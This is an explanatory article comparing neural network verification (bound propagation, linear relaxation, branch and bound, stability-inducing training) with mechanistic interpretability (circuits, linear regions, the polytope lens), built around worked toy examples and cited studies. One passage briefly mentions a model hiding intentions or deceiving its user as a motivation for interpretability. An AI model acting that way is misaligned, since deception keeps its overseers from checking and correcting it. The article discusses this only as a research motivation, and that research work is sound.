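# Do architectures built for easier verification also make neural networks easier to interpret?

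## What a solver and a human reader each need from a network

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which an automatic training process chooses. The people who train a network can run it on as many inputs as they like, but they usually cannot say how it arrives at its outputs or what it will do on an input nobody has tried. Two fields of research work on these problems. Neural network verification uses a program called a solver to prove that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how the computations in a network's parts produce its behaviour.

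Some networks are much easier to verify than others, and some are much easier to interpret, so researchers in both fields now design and train networks with their own task in mind. Some of their designs are similar. For instance, researchers in both fields like to remove most of a network's connections. But a solver and a human reader need quite different things from a network, so one built for the solver may not suit the reader.

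### The verification problem

Most work on verification concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the result of the sum is positive, it passes through unchanged and the neuron is on; if it is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and is off. The network's other operations are all multiplication by constants and addition, so for any fixed choice of which neurons are on and which are off (the activation pattern), the whole network is a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

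Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2)
- output: y = h2 − h1

Suppose an engineer needs y to be at least 0.8 for every allowed input. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs and even a determined search for bad ones can miss them. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small image classifier with a standard search that adjusts pixels to try to cause a mistake, using 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still correctly classified the worst image from that search as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits on pixel changes that the network classified as a two.

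A solver searches for a counterexample, which is a point in the input set that pushes the output into the forbidden range. In the example, a counterexample would be a point in the unit square that gives y < 0.8. If no such point exists, the property holds. A complete verifier is a solver that, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete one may also return "unknown".

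The most common property in the literature is robustness, meaning that the predicted label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Other properties are closer to an engineer's specification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The 45 prototype networks had 300 ReLU neurons each.

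### Why exact verification is hard

The direct way to verify a network is to check every combination of on and off neurons. For any one combination the network is affine, so linear programming, a fast standard technique, can check it. But n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations, which is too many to check when n is 300.

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless many other well-known hard problems can also be solved quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and an "or" of three values q1, q2 and q3 is 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if any of the three is 1 and 0 if all are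 0. The network adds up the outputs of the n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when every clause holds. A solver that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in Katz and colleagues' published proof of NP-completeness. One gap was that real-valued inputs need not behave like true and false. Katz and colleagues had added neurons to force each input close to 0 or 1, but their condition also admits an input of 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and strengthened the result. They showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. A network can therefore look very simple and still be a worst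 case for a solver. The difficulty comes from the switching of the ReLU neurons, and bounding their number makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

### Intervals, lines and branches

Solvers are usable in practice because they can rule out most of the 2^n combinations without checking each one. The method that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on each neuron, layer by layer. In its simplest form, the limits are plain intervals. Gowal and colleagues store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and bias b turns these into a new centre Wμ + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU then applies to both ends of the interval.

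In the example, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The sum inside h1 has centre 0 and radius 1, so it runs from −1 to 1, and h1 runs from 0 to 1. The sum inside h2 runs from 1 to 3, and so does h2. The lower bound on y is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct but too low to prove 0.8. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same inputs. h1 reaches 1 only at x1 = x2 = 1, while h2 drops to 1 only at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. However, the calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

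The intervals show that the sum inside h2 never falls below 1, so h2 is on throughout the square. This makes it a stable neuron, and the solver can replace it with x1 − x2 + 2 without losing precision. The sum inside h1 can have either sign, so h1 can be on or off within the input set. It is an unstable neuron, and the solver may have to consider both cases.

Linear relaxation handles an unstable neuron by trapping it between straight lines. If the sum z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the tightest upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the formula, which amounts to

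ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as the lower line. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Hence y ≥ (x1 − x2 + 2) − (x1 + x2)/2 = 2 + x1/2 − 3x2/2, which has its minimum of 0.5 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. The bound has improved because the inputs stayed in the formula, but it is still below 0.8, and an incomplete verifier would stop here and return "unknown". Such losses are normal. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), even the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time usually certifies a perturbation size 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

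What remains is to branch on h1:

- If h1 is off, y = x1 − x2 + 2, and the minimum is 1.
- If h1 is on, y = (x1 − x2 + 2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 3 − 2·x2, and the minimum is again 1.

So the true minimum is 1, and the property holds comfortably. Complete verifiers automate this loop, which is called branch and bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a solver that first bounds the whole problem. If the bound is inconclusive, the solver splits on an unstable neuron, bounds both halves, discards any half that the bound settles, and continues with the rest. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, so much current research aims to discard cases early. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the inequality that comes with each split to cut away parts of the input set, which removed 96% of the subproblems on some benchmarks.

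A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it. Training methods that reduce the number of unstable neurons are based on this observation.

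Solvers have improved greatly since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is not a success rate for neural networks in general, because participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and those who propose a benchmark often shrink the models first. One benchmark tests vision transformers (the transformer is the architecture behind today's language models), and its two networks have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights each.

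### What an interpreter looks for

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. They describe the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The mechanism they find can differ greatly from the method a person would use. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms.

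Even choosing the parts is difficult. An interpreter would like each neuron, the obvious candidate, to stand for one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "past tense". But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes these overlapping directions as non-orthogonal.

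One response is to train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the first. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations from one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list corresponds to one feature. A transcoder uses the same kind of list to imitate a layer, computing the layer's output from its input. These replacement networks have activation sparsity, meaning that few units are active on any one input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) distinguishes this from weight sparsity, meaning that most connection weights are zero, which some researchers build into the model itself.

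Features explain little until one knows how they interact. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with zero, an average, or values sampled from other inputs, and check whether the output stays about the same. Faithfulness is the degree to which the interpretation matches what the network actually computes. Researchers often measure it as the gap between the circuit's output and the model's, averaged over sample inputs, and set a threshold for what counts as close enough.

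In the two-neuron network, for example, h1 is 0 unless x1 and x2 add up to more than 1, and it peaks when both equal 1, so "both inputs are high" is a fair description of it. A proposed circuit could keep h2 and set h1 to zero. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, this circuit matches the network exactly on half of them, and its average error is 1/6 on an output that runs from 1 to 3. That could reasonably be enough for a reader who wants the gist.

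### Where the demands part

A solver could not stop there, because the circuit is wrong by 1 at x1 = x2 = 1. Since h1 can only lower y, a lower bound on h2 alone proves nothing about y. Solvers also approximate, as the relaxation shows, but their approximations must err on the safe side at every point in the input set, including points that never occur in real data. An interpreter's approximation may err in either direction and needs to be good only on the inputs that matter to the question, usually a sample from some data distribution.

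A human reader also needs a small number of parts that mean something, while a solver needs tight bounds on one formal property and would do equally well if no neuron made sense to a human. The proof that y ≥ 0.8, for example, doesn't use the fact that h1 detects two high inputs. In that network, h1 is easy to describe but forces the solver to branch, whereas h2 requires no branching but is always on and only passes along a weighted sum. This is just one toy network, but it shows that a stable neuron need not be informative.

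Before a solver can start, someone must also write the property to be checked as inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. "The output stays above 0.8" can be written this way, but nobody has such a formula for "the model is not deceiving its user". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists hidden intentions of this sort among the main reasons to look inside a model.

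Still, verification and interpretation both depend on how a network computes its function, as well as on which function it computes, so it is reasonable to hope that one design could serve both. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable. The new network gives the same outputs, but the same property is harder to prove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations. If a network's internal form can be made worse without changing its behaviour, perhaps it can also be made better, but whether the same changes would help both tasks is an open question.

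### Measuring ease of proof, ease of reading and cost

Solver effort is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers report the time per problem and the share of inputs for which the solver finishes a proof within a time limit. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist small perturbations. With a limit of one hour per input, their solver proved the classifier robust on 19% of the inputs, taking an average of 2,970 seconds per input. After they pruned weights and neurons, it proved robustness on 91.58%, with an average of 6.43 seconds and a limit of two minutes.

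An input without a proof may be vulnerable, or the solver may have run out of time, and the share of inputs proved robust does not distinguish the two. In the competition report, one image classifier had 66.04% of its test inputs proved robust, with 6.58% timing out at 1,000 seconds. A wider version had 60.28% proved robust and 14.33% timing out. The share timing out rose by more than the share proved fell, so these figures cannot show whether the wider network is less robust.

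A design's capability penalty is how much worse its accuracy or loss (the error that training minimises) is, or how much more compute it needs, compared with an ordinary network. Pruning Xiao and colleagues' digit classifier lowered its test accuracy from 99.17% to 98.94%, a small drop on an easy task. The penalty includes compute because using more of it can hide worse accuracy or loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that models made sparse for readability lose accuracy but can regain it through scaling, in which case the user needs a bigger model.

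Readability has no direct measure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says the field lacks accepted metrics for whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful. Researchers use proxies instead, most often circuit size, on the convention that a smaller circuit is easier to understand. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that "small" is hard to define, using a toy network with two binary inputs and six parts. The network combines the parts by exclusive or (XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1). The parts are, in order, x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2 and 0, so the output always equals x2.

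A circuit of the first three parts reproduces the output perfectly, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a search that tests only single removals would classify it as minimal. But removing both copies of x1 leaves a one-part circuit that also works, by copying x2. A different circuit, made of one copy of x1 and one copy of x1 XOR x2, works too, and nothing can be removed from it. It mixes x1 into x2 and then cancels it out. The one-part and two-part circuits are both exact on every input, and size doesn't determine which of them, if either, correctly explains a network that contains both routes.

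A circuit's size also depends on what the researcher counts as a part, how much error they tolerate, and what they substitute for the ablated parts. Setting ablated parts to zero can give the rest of the network values it never received in training. A circuit that passes on sampled inputs may also fail on inputs very close to them, which is one reason to check it with a solver.

The other common proxy is the share of neurons or weights for which someone has found a valid description. This can mislead because it counts every neuron equally. Nine tenths of a network's neurons could have valid descriptions while the important computation happens in the remaining tenth. A description also tends to cover what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. People readily see patterns in a handful of examples, and *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that explanations can be artefacts of the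 stories humans impose. Descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features apply to the replacement network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that many of these features may play no causal role in the original model.

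## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions

Branching on h1 in the two-neuron example cut the unit square in two along the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the sum inside h1 is zero. Below the line, h1 is off and the network computes y = x1 − x2 + 2; above it, h1 is on and y = 3 − 2·x2. The two formulas agree on the line, so the output changes slope there but does not jump. Each side is a linear region (or polytope), a flat-sided set of inputs on which a ReLU network computes a single affine function.

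Every ReLU network, however large, divides its inputs into regions and applies one affine formula in each. In principle, the network could be replaced with a list of these regions and their formulas. Solvers handle affine formulas easily and people can read them, so such a list could help with both verification and interpretation. But there are usually far too many regions to list, and a region may not mean anything to a person.

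### Patterns, creases and splines

The activation pattern (or spline code) identifies the region. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, with h1 first, the code is 01 below the line and 11 above it. The codes 10 and 00 occur only outside the square, where x1 − x2 drops below −2 and h2 turns off.

Neurons in the first layer always cut along straight lines, or flat hyperplanes when there are more than two inputs, but neurons in later layers can cut along boundaries that bend. Suppose a second layer contains h3 = ReLU(h2 − h1 − 2), which is on when y exceeds 2. Below the line x1 + x2 = 1, h3 is on when x1 > x2, and above the line, it is on when x2 < 0.5. Its boundary runs diagonally from the corner (0, 0) to the centre of the square, then horizontally to the right-hand edge. The square now has four regions.

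Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that a neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. They also point out that the inputs sharing one activation pattern always form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of those inputs stays in the set. Several of these sets can merge into one larger linear region if the network computes the same formula on all of them, for example because a whole layer has switched off. For almost all choices of weights, the number of activation patterns and the number of linear regions are very similar.

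Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, connect this picture to the older theory of splines, which are functions that join many simple pieces. ReLU(z) is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. That makes it a small case of a max-affine spline, which has the form

s(x) = max over r of (a_r · x + b_r),

where each a_r is a list of slopes and each b_r is an offset. Fitting an ordinary spline means choosing the pieces and also where each one starts and stops, which is a hard joint problem. In a max-affine spline the slopes and offsets already determine the boundaries, because one piece takes over from another wherever the two are equal. A layer of ReLU neurons is a stack of these splines, and a network feeds one stack into the next. For any particular input x, the whole network reduces to

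f(x) = A[x]·x + B[x],

where the brackets indicate that A and B depend on the region that contains x. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the rows of A[x] templates, since the network scores an input by multiplying it with a template entry by entry and adding up the results. In the two-neuron network the template is (1, −1) below the line, with an offset of 2, and (0, −2) above it, with an offset of 3.

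### How many regions there are

Most of the 2^n conceivable patterns of n neurons may not occur for any input. For one hidden layer of N neurons reading d inputs, with the cuts in general position, the exact number of regions is C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d), where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. Two neurons and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as above. With 96 neurons and two inputs there are 4,657 regions, compared with about 8 × 10^28 conceivable patterns.

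Depth can make things much worse, because bent boundaries can cross each other many times. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a typical network has. They proved that, for random weights and under mild conditions on gradients and biases, the average number per unit volume of input space is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. Here T is a constant, and depth doesn't appear in the formula.

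In the simplest case, a network with a single input, a neuron adds a boundary each time its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To add many boundaries, the neuron needs a sum that crosses the threshold many times, which requires either very steep gradients or very careful coordination between weights. Random initialisation is unlikely to produce either, and both seem hard to learn through gradient-based training.

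Their experiments support this. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each for 2,000 epochs to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The network started with roughly 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training increased that number by only a small constant factor. The same architecture trained on handwritten digits had about 96 regions along a typical line through input space, and slightly more when they scrambled some of the labels.

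These counts are along lines and planes, though, and an image has hundreds of input dimensions. The exponent in the bound is the number of inputs, and once there are fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2^N, the maximum possible for N neurons. A single layer of 96 neurons reading a 784-pixel image generically has all 2^96 regions. The "surprisingly few" regions found in low-dimensional slices therefore give little reassurance that the whole input space has few regions.

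In practice, the number of regions that real inputs fall into matters more. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that 220,738 samples run through a small transformer produced 67,313 different patterns in the ReLU neurons of one layer and 145,834 in those of the next, though each layer had only 256 neurons in use. A list of the later layer's regions would therefore be about two thirds as long as the list of inputs. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) develops a theoretical framework for how regions are distributed near the training data and how that distribution relates to robustness and to the representations a network learns.

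### What a solver does with regions

A solver can ignore every region that does not overlap the input set. In the two-neuron network, a proof about the unit square involves two of the four regions. A proof about a small box, such as all points within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.2) in each coordinate, involves only one, because x1 + x2 never exceeds 0.6 there. The network is a single affine function on that box, so its minimum is trivial to find.

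The convexity of the regions also helps verification, since a list of linear inequalities describes each region exactly and linear programming takes such lists as input. A neuron is unstable if its boundary crosses the input set, so training methods that reduce the number of unstable neurons in effect keep region boundaries away from the data.

A person reading the network has a harder job than the solver, because even 50 formulas with 784 coefficients each are hard to understand.

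### Exact explanations of single predictions

The simplest way for a person to use linear regions is to look at one input at a time. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBox, a method that does this. It runs the network on an input, records which neurons are on, removes the ones that are off, and multiplies the remaining weights together layer by layer. This gives the exact linear classifier that the network applies to that input. Its coefficients show how much each pixel counts for or against each class. OpenBox also gives the inequalities that bound the region, so a user can see which inputs the explanation covers. Repeating this over the training data produces a list of all the linear classifiers that the network applies to those data.

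Tiny networks have few activation patterns. Chu and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden neurons to tell apart pairs of clothing items in small greyscale images, using 8,000 training images per pair. The network for ankle boots and bags had 78 of the 1,024 possible patterns, and the network for coats and pullovers had 23.

LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. In a comparison with OpenBox, LIME's simple models often gave different predictions from the network, especially on coats and pullovers, and their predicted probabilities were sometimes below 0 or above 1. OpenBox matched the network on every image, as its design guarantees. In about half of the cases, an image and its nearest neighbour lay in the same region, so OpenBox gave them identical explanations.

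An exact formula can still be a poor explanation. In the two-neuron network, the formula at (0.49, 0.49) shows that raising x1 raises the output, while the formula at (0.51, 0.51) shows that x1 has no effect. Both are correct, but neither shows that h1 responds when both inputs are high, which is the interesting thing about the network. Each formula describes what happens inside one region, but much of what a network has learned lies in how it assigns inputs to regions. If the inputs fall into a very large number of regions, as in the transformer above, the user gets many different formulas and no general account of the model.

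The formulas can also be messy. Chu and colleagues found that their network beat logistic regression on coats and pullovers, with 86.8% test accuracy against 83.9%, but had "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand". They then trained the same architecture under constraints that favour non-negative weights and sparse connections. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 86.7%, and the coefficients now corresponded to recognisable parts such as the collar of a coat. The number of patterns also fell, from 23 to 18 on this task and from 78 to 3 on boots and bags.

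That is a rare case in which one change to training produced both a tidier partition and more readable formulas, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the evidence for readability is the researchers' own judgment of a few pictures, and nobody ran a solver on these networks. Counting the patterns that training images produce also gives little indication of how many a solver would encounter between those images. The networks were also very small, with ten hidden neurons.

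More recently, Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, tried to write out the whole partition with an algorithm that translates a ReLU network into an explicit list of regions and linear functions. They present this translation as a possible path to interpretability, and they also measured how complex the lists become for networks of different sizes. For networks near the size of modern models, that complexity is the main obstacle, and a reader needs some way to treat many regions as one.

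### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed grouping regions by their activation patterns. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of just one neuron, so the network applies nearly the same formula in both unless that neuron has unusually large weights. More generally, the fewer neurons on which two patterns differ (their Hamming distance), the more similar the two formulas should be. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby regions, or polytopes, that transform their inputs in similar ways. They also applied the idea to hidden layers, since a network's later layers divide an earlier layer's activation space in the same way.

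The researchers challenged the common view that features are directions in activation space. On a simple version of that view, lengthening an activation vector should make the feature stronger without changing what it is. But when they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah instead. Longer vectors push some later neurons across their thresholds, which changes the computation. The researchers drew three predictions from their alternative view and tested them on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model.

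They expected to find regions with a single meaning even where neurons and directions have several. To test this, they clustered activation patterns from GPT-2 Small using a standard algorithm. Many clusters had an obvious theme, such as decimal points in numbers, spans of time, or references to figures and tables. This is mildly surprising because an activation pattern records only which neurons are on, not how active they are.

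However, the same experiments also supported the rival view. The researchers used a matrix factorisation method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 Small, expecting that these might mix meanings, but most had only one. A reader also noted in the paper's online discussion that it is quite intuitive for similar inputs to land near each other. Stronger evidence would come from taking a single direction with several meanings and showing that the values along it split into separate meaningful ranges.

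The researchers also predicted that boundaries would be denser between different classes than within one class. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons whose states differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. Without this division, images of different classes would have more boundaries between them simply because they are further apart. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but highly statistically significant, and it grew in layers closer to the output. It was absent in an untrained network.

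The results supported the prediction about scaling less well. If boundaries mark where a direction loses its usual meaning, the predicted class should change as a growing activation vector passes through a dense band of them. Black and colleagues found a dense band, but it lay about halfway between zero and the original vector. Beyond the original vector, boundaries became sparser, yet the predicted class still changed often. The researchers concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

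### What the lens leaves out

Black and colleagues acknowledged that their approach does not yet break a network into features that people can understand separately. Assigning each activation to one cluster allows only one feature at a time, whereas a real input has many. In a photo of a duck on a sunny day, for example, we would like to find "duck" and "sunny" as two parts that also appear in other photos. In the discussion, Sharkey agreed that a small region may well contain a combination of features and that clustering cannot separate them. One idea was to look for directions in the space of activation patterns, but Sharkey expected these to interfere with one another. Black and colleagues were "not sure" whether the approach was worth its extra complexity.

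A more basic objection from the same discussion is that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. Their existence therefore cannot show that they are the right units for explaining what a network has learned. On this view, nonlinear neurons only transform one set of meaningful directions into the next, and researchers should study those directions and the transformations between them.

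Sharkey argued in that exchange that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes, and that polytopes matter only for explaining what a perfectly linear model could not do. The paper's untrained controls are a better answer. Random networks also have boundaries, but only trained networks had a higher density of them between classes and a dense band near zero. So training arranges the boundaries in ways that relate to the task. The class effect is small, though, and a statistical link between the boundaries and the task falls far short of explaining what the network does.

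Transformers give a further reason to favour directions. They normalise the length of an activation vector before each layer processes it, so storing meaning in length would be risky. Sharkey accepted that this could push networks towards directions, and noted that if all boundaries pass through the origin, the regions extend outwards without limit and polytopes essentially become directions. The ReLU layers in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* have this form because they have no biases. Scaling up a vector in one of these layers does not change its activation pattern in that layer, but the samples still had tens of thousands of different patterns.

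Researchers still disagree about how widely linear directions can represent a network's concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* separates a strong hypothesis, that linear directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weaker one, that they suit only some concepts, and cites substantial evidence against the strong version. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), by contrast, argues that any model whose parts communicate through linear operations must have directions with a stable meaning. Sharkey has since moved to a different unit, and in a podcast interview, AXRP's *41* (2025), describes a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

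### Smooth activations blur the regions

Most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU or SwiGLU instead of ReLU. These functions curve where ReLU has a corner, so there are no exact linear regions to list.

In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) replace a ReLU neuron's hard choice between the pieces 0 and z with a soft one. The soft version assigns the pieces probabilities proportional to e^0 = 1 and e^z, and outputs their weighted average. The weight on z is e^z/(1 + e^z), which is the sigmoid function σ(z), so the output is z·σ(z), an activation function known as the sigmoid gated linear unit. At z = 5 the weight is 0.993, and the neuron behaves almost exactly like a ReLU that is on. At z = 0.5 the weight is only 0.62, and the output is 0.31 where ReLU would give 0.5. Adding an adjustable setting for how sharp the choice is yields the swish function, which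 becomes ReLU at one extreme and purely linear at the other.

The activation pattern thus becomes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that change with every small movement of the input. A person can still cluster or round these lists to see roughly which neurons are on. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each smooth activation with a piecewise-linear approximation, so the idea of a region still applies. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, poses a separate difficulty because it multiplies activations from different positions together. Black and colleagues left open how to define polytopes for it.

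An approximate partition may be good enough for someone trying to understand the network. Losing the exact partition matters more for a solver, because fixing the state of every neuron no longer reduces the network to an affine function that linear programming can handle. The solver can still use guaranteed bounds on the curved activation functions. But a proof about a piecewise-linear copy of a model applies to the model itself only if someone also bounds the difference between the two on every input in the set.

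## Training networks to be easier for a solver

Researchers usually train a network first and try to verify it afterwards. Xiao and colleagues argued that this misses an opportunity to use training to make the network easier for a solver to verify. They call this co-design. It changes the network but not the solver, so it should work with most training procedures and with better solvers as they appear. Some earlier methods trained networks to suit one particular bounding technique, and those techniques worked much less well on networks trained in other ways.

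Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have few nonzero weights and few unstable neurons. Both properties make proofs much faster. They reduce accuracy very little on an easy task, but much more on a harder one.

### Shrinking the weights

The researchers started with adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for small changes to the training images that cause mistakes, then trains the network on the changed images. The network had to classify handwritten digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training alone produced the hard-to-verify classifier mentioned earlier. The solver found proofs for only 19% of the images, and it was so slow that the researchers tried only 100.

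They then added L1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and drives many weights towards zero. The share of images proved robust rose to 82.17%, even though the time limit per image was now two minutes instead of an hour, and the average solving time fell to 22 seconds. Setting every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero then raised the share to 89.13% and cut the average time to 12 seconds. Test accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, to 98.99%.

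Xiao and colleagues attribute the speed-up to a smaller task for the solver. Their solver turns the network into a system of linear constraints, and zero weights leave fewer variables in each constraint. The interval formula suggests a second reason. A layer turns the radius r of its inputs into |W|r, so if all inputs to a neuron have the same radius, the sum of the neuron's absolute weights determines how wide its bounds are. L1 regularisation reduces this sum, so it tightens the bounds even where no weight reaches zero. Tighter bounds make it possible to prove more neurons stable.

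In the last step before adding the new penalty, the researchers simplified some neurons. If a neuron was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced it with zero. If a neuron was off for fewer than 10%, they let its sum pass through unchanged. The solver never has to branch on either replacement. The resulting network was the control for the later experiments.

### The stability penalty

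Suppose a neuron's sum has the lower bound l and the upper bound u on the input set. The neuron is stable if l and u have the same sign, so one could reward training for every neuron where the signs match. But a sign jumps from −1 to 1 without passing through the values in between, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function:

penalty = −tanh(1 + u·l)

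The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the bounds l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the bounds are far from zero on opposite sides, the penalty is close to 1. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a chosen weight times the sum of all neurons' penalties.

In the two-neuron network, the sum inside h1 runs from −1 to 1, so its penalty is −tanh(1 − 1) = 0. The sum inside h2 runs from 1 to 3, so its penalty is −tanh(1 + 3), or about −1. That is almost as low as the penalty can go, so training can noticeably reduce only h1's penalty.

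One way to stabilise h1 is to change its bias from −1 to −2. The sum then runs from −2 to 0, the penalty drops to −0.76, and h1 is off throughout the square. The network reduces to y = x1 − x2 + 2. The solver no longer needs to branch, and even plain interval arithmetic is enough to prove that y is at least 1, where it previously gave a lower bound of 0. But the network now computes a simpler function. At x1 = x2 = 1 it outputs 2 instead of 1, and no part of it responds to both inputs being high.

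Changing the bias from −1 to 0 would reduce the penalty by the same amount. The sum would run from 0 to 2, h1 would always be on, and the network would compute y = 2 − 2·x2. This network is just as easy to verify, but y now falls to 0 when x2 = 1, which violates the requirement that y stay above 0.8. Since both changes lower the penalty equally, only the ordinary loss can favour the one that does less damage.

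The penalty requires bounds on every neuron for every training image, so the bounds must be quick to compute. Xiao and colleagues used intervals, with an improvement for neurons that are always on. Suppose one neuron computes z + 2, another computes 2 − z, and z lies between 0 and 1. Plain intervals put the neurons' sum between 3 and 5, but since both are always on, z cancels out and the sum is exactly 4. In the third layer of their digit networks, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable neurons by up to 128.5%, and the improved version by less than 36.8%. Overestimates are safe because every neuron that really is unstable still receives a penalty.

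### What stability buys and costs

With a heavy penalty, a digit classifier had 16% as many unstable neurons as the control and the solver ran 65 times faster, but test accuracy was one percentage point lower. Lighter penalties made the solver 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the speed-up was only 1.6 to 3.7 times.

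The table compares the control networks with networks that also had the stability penalty. "Survived attack" is the share of test images that the network still classified correctly after a 40-step search for a harmful change.

| Task and perturbation | Test accuracy, control → penalty | Survived attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
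| Digits, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 93.14% → 93.14% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
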